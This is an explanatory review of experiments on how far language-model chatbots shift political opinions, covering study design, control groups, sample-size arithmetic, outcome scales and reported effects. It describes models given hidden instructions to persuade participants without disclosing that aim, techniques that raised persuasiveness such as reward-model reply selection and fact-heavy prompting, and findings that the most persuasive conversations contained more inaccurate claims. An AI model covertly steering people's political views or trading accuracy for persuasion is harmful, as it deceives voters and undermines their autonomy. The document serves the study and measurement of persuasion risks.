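# Measuring political persuasion by language models: designs, outcome measures and their validity

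## What a political persuasion experiment measures

A political persuasion experiment tests whether a message changes what people think about a policy or candidate, how they intend to vote, or what they do. Researchers have recently used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do the persuading. Participants in an online survey chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and the researchers compare them with people who did not have this chat. The persuasive effect is the difference in average outcome between the two groups.

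Elections made the question urgent. A realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, but a shift of that size can still matter in a close race. A chatbot can respond to each voter's own objections and hold many conversations at once. One reason to study chatbots, according to Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, is that the main ones already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran their experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

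Before 2025 most experiments used static messages, short texts written by a model that participants read but could not reply to. Chen and colleagues argued that this format might understate how persuasive models can be, since research on door-to-door canvassing had often found long conversations especially persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used models as a tool for testing older theories of persuasion. Live conversation then became the usual format. Two large studies published in December 2025 used it, one by Lin and colleagues and the other by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, titled *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Later work has applied the method to newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, randomly assigned participants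 to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### One participant's path through a study

The first of Hackenburg and colleagues' three studies shows the usual sequence. A British adult signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The participant writes a few sentences about the one thing they would change in the world, and GPT-4 screens out incoherent answers. The participant then reads a consent form, which says that the study may involve talking with an AI model, and answers questions about age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. A long question about news habits contains a buried instruction to pick a particular answer, which catches people who are not reading.

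The software now draws one of ten policies at random. Suppose it is the proposal that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The participant answers three questions on scales from 0 to 100: whether they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the score on the second question, so that 100 always means full agreement with the stance. The participant also gives their reasons in a text box.

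The study then assigns each participant to a condition at random, which makes it an experiment. The participant has a 75% chance of having a persuasive conversation, a 5% chance of reading a static message of about 200 words that argues for the same stance, and a 20% chance of joining the control group. Most of the control group have a control conversation, a chat with a model on a neutral topic, and the others read a non-political text. The study also randomizes which model the participant talks to, whether that model is given the participant's first answers, and which of eight styles of argument it uses.

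In a persuasive conversation, the model has instructions, hidden from the participant, to win support for a specified stance, or strengthen existing support, without revealing this aim. The participant must complete two turns and may continue to ten for the same fixed fee. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The participant then answers the same three opinion questions again, sees their earlier and later scores side by side, explains any difference, and rates the conversation.

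The session ends with a debriefing, which discloses that the model was meant to persuade, warns that models make mistakes, invites anyone whose views changed to think about why, and explains how participants can withdraw their data. The disclosure has to wait until the end because participants who know the aim may answer to please the researchers or to defy them. Lin and colleagues not only withheld the aim but told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Their debriefing corrected this by explaining that the models had instructions to favour a candidate and that participants should not treat the models' messages as impartial advice.

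The format of the conversation varies between studies. Lin and colleagues fixed the chat at three rounds and let participants choose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. Conversations in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues were short, with a median of 98.5 words from the participant and 258 from the chatbot.

### Random assignment and the average effect

People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. They may be more interested in politics or more trusting of AI, so comparing the two groups would mix these differences with the effect of the chat. Random assignment removes this problem because chance alone decides who gets which conversation, which makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. Researchers can check whether the groups match on the traits they did measure, and in the US experiment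 by Lin and colleagues, they matched closely on more than 20.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If a persuasive chat annoys people who disagree with it and they leave, those who remain will look persuaded even if no one changed their mind. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. They therefore reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held (July 2025 preprint).

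Y(1) is the answer a person would give after the persuasive chat, and Y(0) is the answer the same person would give after a control conversation. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). No study can observe this effect, because each person has only one of the two conversations. But under random assignment, the difference between the two groups' average answers is an unbiased estimate of the average effect across everyone.

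The first opinion question makes the estimate sharper. Hackenburg and colleagues fit a regression of roughly this form:

final opinion = a + b × (1 if persuasive chat, 0 if control) + c × first opinion + error

Here b is the persuasive effect. People start with very different views, and the term for first opinion accounts for much of that variation, which narrows the margin of error around b. A before-and-after change in the treatment group alone would be weaker evidence, because people often answer the same question differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the persuasion.

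An average effect of 10 points could mean that every participant moved 10 points, or that one in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move. The chat may also have moved some participants in the opposite direction. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by estimating the effect within subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the stance. The second figure is also an average, so it can't be used to identify which participants changed their minds because of the model.

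Most of these results are in percentage points (pp), a unit with two meanings. A percentage point can be one point on a 0–100 opinion scale, as in the figures just given, or one person in every hundred, as when a chat raises the share of people who support a policy from 40% to 45%, an effect of 5 pp. The same experiment can produce both kinds of number. Chen and colleagues asked about college benefits for undocumented immigrants on five-point scales, and their chatbot raised the average answer to three such questions by 0.363 of a scale point. It also raised the share of people who expressed any support for one of the three policies, in-state tuition, by about 13 pp. Only people who moved into support add to the second figure, however far everybody else moved.

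Relative percentages can also confuse readers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a static message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. They also describe this difference as "52% more persuasive", which is correct but sounds much larger.

### Preregistration

A typical study has several outcomes, many subgroups and more than one defensible way of running the regression. Researchers who look at all of them and report the most striking result have a good chance of reporting noise. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan on a public site such as the Open Science Framework, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can then separate the planned tests from the exploratory ones the researchers added later.

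In their US experiment, Lin and colleagues preregistered two outcomes. Candidate preference was a 0–100 rating between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and voting likelihood was how likely people said they were to vote. Their analysis of vote intention, the candidate people would choose if the election were held that day, was exploratory. They also disclosed that they had departed from their plan by controlling for people's original answers when measuring how much of the effect lasted until a later survey. They showed that the results were almost the same without this control.

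Preregistering an analysis plan does not by itself correct for running many tests. Lin and colleagues ran 78 tests on voting likelihood in the US experiment, counting robustness checks. If the chats had no effect, about four of those tests would still, on average, be significant at the usual 5% threshold. They therefore also reported q-values, which are corrected to limit the expected share of false positives among the results a study declares significant. Neither preregistration nor q-values can show whether the opinion question was a good measure.

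### Attitudes, votes and actions

In this literature, "persuasion" can mean changing at least three things. The most common is an attitude, such as support for a policy or warmth towards a candidate. The second is a vote, which experiments can normally measure only by asking people how they plan to vote. The third is a political action, such as signing a petition, giving money or turning out to vote.

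One of these targets can change without the others, even in a single person. Someone who moves from 15 to 35 on a 0–100 scale has changed their attitude considerably but will probably vote as before. A move from 49 to 52 is a trivial change in attitude but may change a vote. A committed supporter at 100 cannot move any higher on the scale, though a conversation might still persuade that person to turn out to vote. Campaigns treat this as a separate task, called mobilisation.

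In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions. Models tried to persuade British participants to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Participants also reported how far they supported each petition's cause. The chats increased both support and signing, but across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the size of the effect on support had almost no correlation with the size of the effect on signing (0.05). With only 15 noisy estimates, this result is still compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. A second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, also found no significant correlation.

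Their exploratory analysis suggests a reason. The gains in support came mainly from people who had not backed the cause before, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where the models shifted candidate preference mostly among a candidate's opponents and raised voting likelihood mostly among the candidate's supporters. A study that measured only attitudes would miss almost all of the effect on existing supporters. So a model that shifts attitudes a lot may not be the one a campaign would want for getting out the vote, and measuring attitudes is not a safe substitute for measuring votes or actions.

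### Receiving a message and accepting it

All three targets require the message to reach the person. The political scientist John Zaller built this requirement into an influential theory of public opinion. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, describes opinion change as first receiving a political message and then accepting or rejecting it. His 1992 book developed this into the Receive-Accept-Sample model, drawing on ideas that he later acknowledged were often a decade or more old.

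In this theory, people receive a message when they are exposed to it and understand it. *Testing the RAS Model*, a conference paper on the 1988 Canadian election, explains that reception depends mainly on political awareness, since people who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who ignore it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout on the theory's axioms, people resist accepting arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. More politically aware people are therefore easier to reach, but harder to persuade when a message goes against their leanings.

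Most experiments with language models measure only acceptance, as Chen and colleagues point out. The procedure guarantees or nearly guarantees reception. Participants are paid, a writing test and an attention check screen out careless respondents, and the survey does not advance until the participant has done a required minimum. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the minimum was 30 seconds on the page. This design is called forced exposure. It suits studies of which arguments work, because every participant in the persuasive group has seen the argument.

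The effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those voters. If a chat moves its participants by 8 points and one voter in fifty would have such a chat, the average voter moves by 0.16 points. Even this estimate assumes that those voters respond like paid participants. Zaller's theory gives some reason to doubt that, because people who would seek out a political conversation are likely to be more politically aware than average and so better able to resist persuasion, whereas a paid survey also reaches people who would normally never hear the message.

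In Zaller's 1991 article, citizens are exposed to two opposing streams of communication, and opinion shifts with their relative strength. The standard design leaves out the opposing stream. In a typical chat, a participant hears one side for several minutes and answers the opinion questions immediately afterwards. During a campaign, the other side would also be making its case, and, as Vargiu and Nai observe, people can ignore a source they do not want to hear.

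## Comparison groups and the size of an effect

An experiment can test persuasion in both directions by assigning a separate group to each side. Around the US election, Lin and colleagues had some participants talk with a model that favoured Harris and others with a model that favoured Trump. Comparing those two groups measures how far apart the models moved people, while comparing either group with people who had no political chat measures the effect of one model. The first comparison usually produces a larger number.

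An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. A researcher randomly divides participants into three groups and asks how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that buses should be free. Each group averages 50 at first. The first group has a control conversation about gardening, and its average rises to 51. The second talks with a model that argues for free buses, and its average rises to 61. The third talks with a model that argues against free buses, and its average falls to 44.

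| Comparison | Calculation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded group, after against before | 61 − 50 | 11 |
| Persuaded group against control group | 61 − 51 | 10 |
| Persuaded group against opposing group | 61 − 44 | 17 |

A headline could report any of these numbers as how far the chatbot moved people. The 11 points include one point of drift that happened without any persuasion. The 17 points are the sum of 10 from the argument for free buses and 7 from the argument against. Reading 17 as the effect of the chat arguing for free buses, compared with no chat, overstates that effect by 70%. Halving 17 gives 8.5, the average of the two effects but not the effect of either model.

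When two persuasive models argue opposite sides of an issue, both groups discuss it with an AI, so little differs between them except the direction of the argument. The larger gap is also easier to detect, since a 17-point difference needs only about a third as many participants as a 10-point one. But without a control group, the researcher can't tell how much of the 17-point difference each model produced.

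### What a control group holds constant

The simplest control group does nothing between the two sets of questions, or sees a blank page. The measured persuasive effect then includes everything that differs between a nine-minute chat and no chat, such as the novelty of talking with an AI and any goodwill from a friendly exchange. A placebo video on an unrelated subject fills the time but involves no typing or AI. A control conversation matches the treatment more closely, because both groups write to a model and read its replies. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control conversations covered subjects such as dogs, printed books and Android phones.

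Having the control group chat about an unrelated subject matters most when the political issue is AI itself. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested whether chatbots shift opinions in the same direction as organised public deliberation does, and six of its twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots interact. Using a chatbot for a few minutes might change someone's views on those topics whatever the chatbot wrote. The researchers therefore had a quarter of the participants, the control group, talk to a chatbot about travel. If the control group had not used a chatbot, any effect of using one would have been counted as an effect of the discussion.

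If the control group chats about travel, only the persuasive group spends several minutes thinking about the political issue, so the measured effect includes whatever that thinking does by itself. Giving the control group a balanced discussion of the same policy would separate the effect of thinking about the issue from the effect of the persuasion. Whether a study should separate them depends on its question. A campaign deciding whether to launch a chatbot wants to compare what happens with and without it, so a control group that does nothing is reasonable.

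A "control" group can itself have the persuasive conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their party, and the correction was 28% smaller in this group than in a "neutral control" group, which also had the corrective conversation. The 28% therefore measures the effect of the warning, not how persuasive the conversation was.

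### Adjusting for the first answer

The groups in the bus example all started at exactly 50, which real groups rarely do. The regression from the previous section deals with chance differences at the start, and it extends easily to three groups:

final opinion = a + b₁ × (1 if persuaded, 0 if not) + b₂ × (1 if opposed, 0 if not) + c × first opinion + error

Here b₁ is 10, b₂ is −7, and the gap between them is 17. If the persuaded group had happened to start 2 points above the control group and c were 0.8, the regression would subtract 1.6 points from the raw difference. It wouldn't subtract the full 2 because an unusually high first answer partly reflects temporary influences, and people who give one tend to answer closer to the average the next time, which is called regression to the mean.

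Regression to the mean is a good reason to distrust before-and-after changes among people who start at one end of the scale. In the second study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the slope c was 0.79 among people who had a persuasive chat. For models without special training in persuasion, the fitted line predicts that an opponent who starts at 10 will end at 27.5, while a supporter who starts at 90 will end at 90.7. The opponent seems to have moved more than 17 points and the supporter less than one. Some of that difference would appear without any persuasion, and the change among opponents in the control group shows how much to discount.

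Adjustment also saves a great deal of money. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the final answers, r is the correlation between first and final answers, and d is the difference that the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With a standard deviation of 30 and no adjustment, which amounts to setting r to zero, detecting a difference of 1 pp on the opinion scale takes about 14,100 people per group. If r is 0.8, the term in brackets falls to 0.36 and about 5,100 are enough. Simply subtracting the first answer from the final one would take about 5,650.

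These assumptions are realistic and perhaps a little pessimistic, since they leave a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment, while the margins of error in the second study by Hackenburg and colleagues imply about 15.

The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is meant to detect, so a 10-point effect needs only about 50 people per group. A small study can therefore establish that a chatbot persuades people, but researchers need thousands of participants to find out whether one chatbot, or one way of instructing it, persuades slightly better than another.

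### Many comparisons in one experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their three studies around differences of this size. They tested 19 models on 707 UK policy stances. For each persuasive conversation, the software randomly chose the model, the style of argument and the use of personal information separately. The later studies also randomized whether the model had extra help in being persuasive. In this factorial design, a single chat with GPT-4.5 in a storytelling style counts towards the estimates for both GPT-4.5 and storytelling, so the researchers don't need a new sample for every question.

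Each of the main results has its own comparison group:

| What changed | Compared with | Difference (pp on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 200-word static message by GPT-4o | +2.94 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 200-word static message by GPT-4.5 | +3.60 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | Trend across 17 models | +1.59 |
| Automatic selection of the most persuasive reply, open models | Same models without it | +2.32 |
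| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction to be as persuasive as possible | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | Same set-up without it | +0.43 |

Most of these comparisons are between two persuasive treatments and don't use the control group. The control group matters for absolute figures, such as the average effect of 9.4 pp. It made up 20% of the sample in the first study but only 5% in the other two. In the third study, it had about 1,070 people, compared with roughly 5,500 for each of the three main models. If the average in such a small group ended up half a point too low by chance, the estimated effect of every model in that study would be half a point too high, but the ranking of the models would stay the same.

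Dropout also affects the absolute figures. In the second study, 1.5% of the control group left before the final opinion questions, compared with 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5. Assuming that everyone who left kept their first opinion lowers the estimated effect of GPT-4.5 from 11.4 to 11.0 pp.

### 76,977 responses from 42,357 people

Hackenburg and colleagues give the sample as 76,977 participants in the published abstract. A University of Oxford news release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), rounds this to "nearly 77,000 UK participants". The figure is the sum of the three studies, which had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants with usable answers, so it counts anyone who took part in more than one study more than once. In the methods section of the accepted manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues report 42,357 different individuals,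 based on Prolific account numbers, which means the average person took part 1.8 times. If nobody entered the same study twice, at least 17,000 people must have been in two or three studies.

Conversations give a larger total again, of more than 91,000, because many participants in the first study had two persuasive chats.

Repeat participation does little harm to the comparisons, because each study assigned conditions at random and so spread people with earlier experience across all the groups. But the results come from a little over half as many people as the abstract suggests, which matters when judging how varied the sample is. Averages across the three studies also contain less independent information than they would if no one had taken part more than once.

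Participants who returned for the second or third study had probably read the debriefing from an earlier one, so withholding the aim until the end protected the measurement only in their first study. A control group of people with the same experience doesn't solve this, because only the persuasive group has an argument to resist or go along with. Estimating the effects separately for new and returning participants would show whether this matters.

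### Why sample hundreds of issues

The first conversations in the first study covered ten stances that Hackenburg and colleagues took from YouGov polls. They chose policies with moderate public support, so that opinion had room to change, and balanced left-leaning with right-leaning positions. For the rest of the research, they used GPT-4o to filter 611 topics from YouGov's website down to 384 and to write 360 stances across 15 areas of British politics, half of them liberal and half conservative. After removing unclear or awkward entries by hand, they had 697.

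An experiment on one or two issues can produce a very precise estimate that holds only for those issues. Effects can vary by issue because people may already know the arguments about one policy and have never thought about another. Suppose that a model's true effect varies across issues with a standard deviation of 4 points. The effect on one randomly chosen issue will typically differ from the average across issues by about 4 points, and adding participants doesn't reduce this error. Averaging over two issues reduces it to about 2.8 points, over ten to 1.3, and over 697 to 0.15.

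However, the study provides little evidence about any particular policy. The third study divided 19,812 participants among 697 stances, or about 28 people per stance, of whom one or two were in the control group. The average effect also depends on which policies are included. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. An average over hundreds of policies, many of them obscure, may therefore be larger than the effect on an issue that voters have argued about for years.

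In this case the short list of ten stances gave much the same result as the long list of 697. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 percentage points on the short list and 9.0 on the long one.

### Conversation against a static message

Reading a persuasive text and having a persuasive conversation are both treatments, so the difference between them estimates what conversation adds. For GPT-4o, the static message moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points and conversation added 2.94 points, similar to the gain for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had earlier found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues call the contrast sharp and note that the earlier research was smaller in scale. A study with a modest sample could also easily miss a three-point difference.

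The larger study does not show why conversation was more persuasive than the short message. People who had a conversation saw more arguments, spent more time on them, and could raise their own objections. Any of these differences could account for the extra three points. To isolate the effect of being able to reply, a researcher could have some participants read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would match the length and content without letting them respond.

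### Why models differ in more than size

To find out whether larger models persuade better, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each model's effect against the control group and fitted a line through the results. They measured size by the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved opinion by 1.2 pp, barely distinguishable from zero. Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 5,000 times as many operations, moved opinion by 8.7 pp. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in operations was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The line is fitted to only 22 estimates, some of them for the same model in different studies, so it is less certain than the large number of participants might suggest.

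Comparing models as their developers release them mixes the effect of size with the effects of other differences. After pre-training, developers post-train a model, which shapes how it answers people, and they rarely disclose the details. One released model may give longer replies than another, or cite more facts, for reasons unrelated to its size. The researchers therefore gave ten open models the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations from which they had removed refusals. Among these models, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 pp. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is compatible with either no benefit from size or a substantial one.

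Models of the same size can differ in persuasiveness because of their post-training. Qwen1.5-72B moved opinion by 6.3 pp after the researchers' post-training and by 8.7 pp in its developer's chat version. In the third study, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which the researchers believe is the same size. The fitted line predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 pp, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

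Models given identical post-training still differ in more than size. Qwen1.5-32B and the eight-billion-parameter Llama model were trained with almost the same amount of computing power, but their effects in the first study were 7.4 and 5.2 pp respectively. Different companies trained them on different data. For closed models, the size is a guess. The accepted manuscript contains two estimates for GPT-4o, one four times the other. On the fitted line, a fourfold difference in size corresponds to a difference of about 1 pp in the effect.

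It is also uncertain whether the gains in persuasion from larger models eventually flatten. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that static messages gained less persuasiveness with each increase in model size. They suggested that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they wrote more coherently and consistently. In the conversation experiments, a straight line fitted the results across models adequately. Among the ten open models, a curve predicted the results slightly better, but by less than two standard errors.

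Out-of-the-box comparisons remain useful for judging the products that people can use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), for example, compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. Such a ranking can show which released model persuades most under the same instructions, but not whether the difference comes from size, post-training or something else that varies between companies.

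### Training, instructions and personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained models to imitate 9,270 conversations that had left participants more favourable than their first answers and backgrounds would predict. This increased the persuasive effect by 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

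The other method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.32 pp for the open models. It raised the small Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that their developers had already post-trained, it added only 0.63 pp on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between.

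Instructions mattered about as much. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 pp more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, although later work found that this instruction doesn't help every model. Telling a model to use deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the other person's views and listening, made it 1.5 pp less persuasive than the basic instruction did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the same techniques may work better when a human uses them, for instance if people think an AI has less empathy.

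Personal information had the smallest effect, an average gain of 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Depending on the study, either the model or the system that selected its replies could use the participant's initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with details such as age and party. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no statistically significant difference between tailored and generic messages by GPT-4. The two findings are compatible because most experiments are too small to detect a gain of 0.43 pp, which takes about 27,500 people per group under the assumptions used earlier.

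### Counting and checking the claims

Because the fact-based instruction succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues examined what the models had told people. GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from 668,823 messages, excluding common knowledge, for a total of 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers classed as accurate.

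To validate the procedure, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages. Their average ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. Agreement would probably be lower on a typical batch of messages, because the researchers chose these to be evenly spread from no claims to ten and from wholly inaccurate to wholly accurate, and a wide spread raises a correlation. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than some later models. The correlations also don't show whether the automatic ratings were too lenient or too harsh overall.

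The absolute accuracy rates should also be treated with some caution because they vary between studies. With the instruction to use facts, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second study and 72% in the third, a gap larger than the effect of the instruction within either study. Comparisons within a study are safer, but conversations without any claims have no accuracy score, which excluded about a quarter of conversations from the analysis of post-training for the open models. Since the treatments affect how many claims a model makes, the groups are no longer fully comparable after these exclusions.

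Within studies, greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, with no clear change in persuasion.

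False claims might persuade people better than true ones, or a model that makes more claims might make more mistakes. To test the first possibility, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B that it could invent evidence. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-based instruction, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could have detected only a very strong effect of falsehood. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

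Across the eight styles of argument, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the style, not the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims may also sound more confident or write more. An experiment that varied the number of claims while holding length and tone constant would test the effect of claims more directly.

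Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much the most persuasive combinations could move opinion. They used a machine-learning model to predict the most persuasive conditions, making each prediction from data that excluded the conversations in question. Simply picking the best results from thousands of conversations would have exaggerated the effect, because some results are high by chance. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinion by 15.9 pp, and by 26.1 pp among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

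## Attitude scales and ratings of persuasiveness

The size of a persuasive effect also depends on the question participants answer. Most of the figures so far come from 0–100 agreement scales. Chen and colleagues used five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and some surveys offer seven points.

A five-point scale has four steps, so one step equals 25 points on a 0–100 scale. By that conversion, the chatbot's 0.363-point effect on immigration attitudes is about 9 points out of 100, close to the average of 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The conversion is rough because people may use the two scales differently. Someone who would move from 65 to 73 on the longer scale might choose "agree" both times on the shorter one.

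### Measurement error and averaged answers

An answer on any scale combines a person's opinion with some error. People misread questions, answer in a hurry, or give a slightly different number for a view that hasn't changed. Random error doesn't bias the estimated difference between two groups, but it makes the estimate less precise.

Averaging the answers to several questions reduces this problem because the errors partly cancel. If the error in each answer has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the errors are independent, the error in the average of three answers has a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √3, or about 8.7 points.

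Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Chen and colleagues therefore worded two of their three immigration statements against the policy, saying for instance that it "would be wrong" to give undocumented immigrants the same benefits to pay for college. They reversed the scores on those two before averaging, so a habit of agreeing raised one score and lowered the other two.

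However, an index can cover more topics than the conversation did. In that experiment the chatbot argued for in-state college tuition, and it raised support for that policy by 15.5 percentage points according to the appendix, or about 13 according to the main text. Support for government help with college costs rose by only 9.7 points, and support for equal benefits by 12. Adding loosely related questions to an index makes it more precise but can reduce the measured effect.

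### Ceilings and thresholds

A participant who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, however convincing the argument. This limit, called a ceiling effect, lowers the average effect when many participants already agree with the persuader, and it can make two persuaders look more alike than they are.

One way to avoid ceiling effects is to have the chatbot argue only with opponents. In the second study of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the first opinion question allowed no neutral answer, and the chatbot then took the side that the participant had rejected, so every participant had room to move towards its position. The results therefore apply only to winning over opponents, not to strengthening the views of supporters.

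An average also gives shifts of the same size equal weight, wherever they occur on the scale. A person who drops from 100 to 98 and one who drops from 51 to 49 each contribute −2. The first is still a firm supporter and may just have placed the slider less carefully, while the second has moved from leaning in favour to leaning against.

Researchers often count such crossings by recoding answers as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. The average is then the share of people who support the policy, which is easier to understand than a fraction of a scale point. But this binary measure misses a move from "strongly disagree" to neutral, even though it records a move from neutral to "agree" as a change from 0 to 1.

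The same average movement can therefore produce very different numbers of new supporters. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.434 scale points on the minimum wage and 0.476 on college tuition, a difference of about 10%. After recoding, the effects were 12.5 and 20.3 percentage points, a difference of more than 60%. Starting positions probably explain much of this gap. Average support for a higher minimum wage was about 4 out of 5, and the chatbot argued against it, so many participants could move a step towards its position without becoming opponents.

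Recoding can also reduce precision. In the first study of the 2026 benchmark, the models' combined effect on minimum-wage opinion was about 29 times its standard error on the full scale, but only 19 times after recoding. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so this loss was about the same as from discarding half the participants.

### When the measures disagree

The choice between the full scale and the binary measure can change which persuader appears to win:

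| Comparison | Binary measure (percentage points) | Five-point scale (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisement minus chatbot, three issues combined | 0.1 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, minimum wage | 11.7 and 12.7 | 0.518 and 0.460 |
| Fact-based and plain instructions, immigration | 19.6 and 21.0 | 0.581 and 0.556 |

The first row comes from the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which some participants watched an advertisement and others talked with a chatbot. The two did not differ significantly on the binary measure (p = 0.896). The paper reports the difference as 0.001 percentage points, but 0.001 is a proportion, so the difference is 0.1 percentage points. On the full scale, the advertisement was statistically significantly more persuasive (p = 0.018).

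That lead is small, equivalent to about 1.5 points out of 100, and comes mostly from one issue. The advertisement led by 0.131 scale points on whether transgender people should be able to use the toilets that match their gender. On the other two issues, the gap was no more than 0.033 in either direction. Among participants who had initially opposed the persuader's position, the combined lead was 0.044 and no longer significant. The full-scale results are therefore some evidence for the advertisement, but not enough to expect it to win on other issues.

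The other two rows come from the first study of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 scored higher than Grok 4 on the full scale but lower on the binary measure. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so the reversal is a reason to distrust the ranking of models with similar scores.

The paper found no overall advantage on its binary measure from telling models to concentrate on facts. On the full scale, the fact-based instruction was ahead on both issues in the first study, by 0.053 points on the minimum wage and 0.025 on immigration. Neither lead is clearly different from zero, but both are in the same direction as the effect Hackenburg and colleagues found on their 0–100 scales.

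The researchers specified the binary measure in their analysis plan before seeing the results. That measure suits a referendum, where the number of people who cross into support matters most. The full scale is usually better for finding out which of two arguments is stronger.

### Asking how persuasive a message is

Measuring change requires a comparison group and often thousands of participants. Asking people how convincing they find a message is much cheaper, and researchers call this rating perceived message effectiveness. Much of the literature on language models still measures these perceptions, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). For example, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which participants rated GPT-3's vaccine messages as more effective than official US messages.

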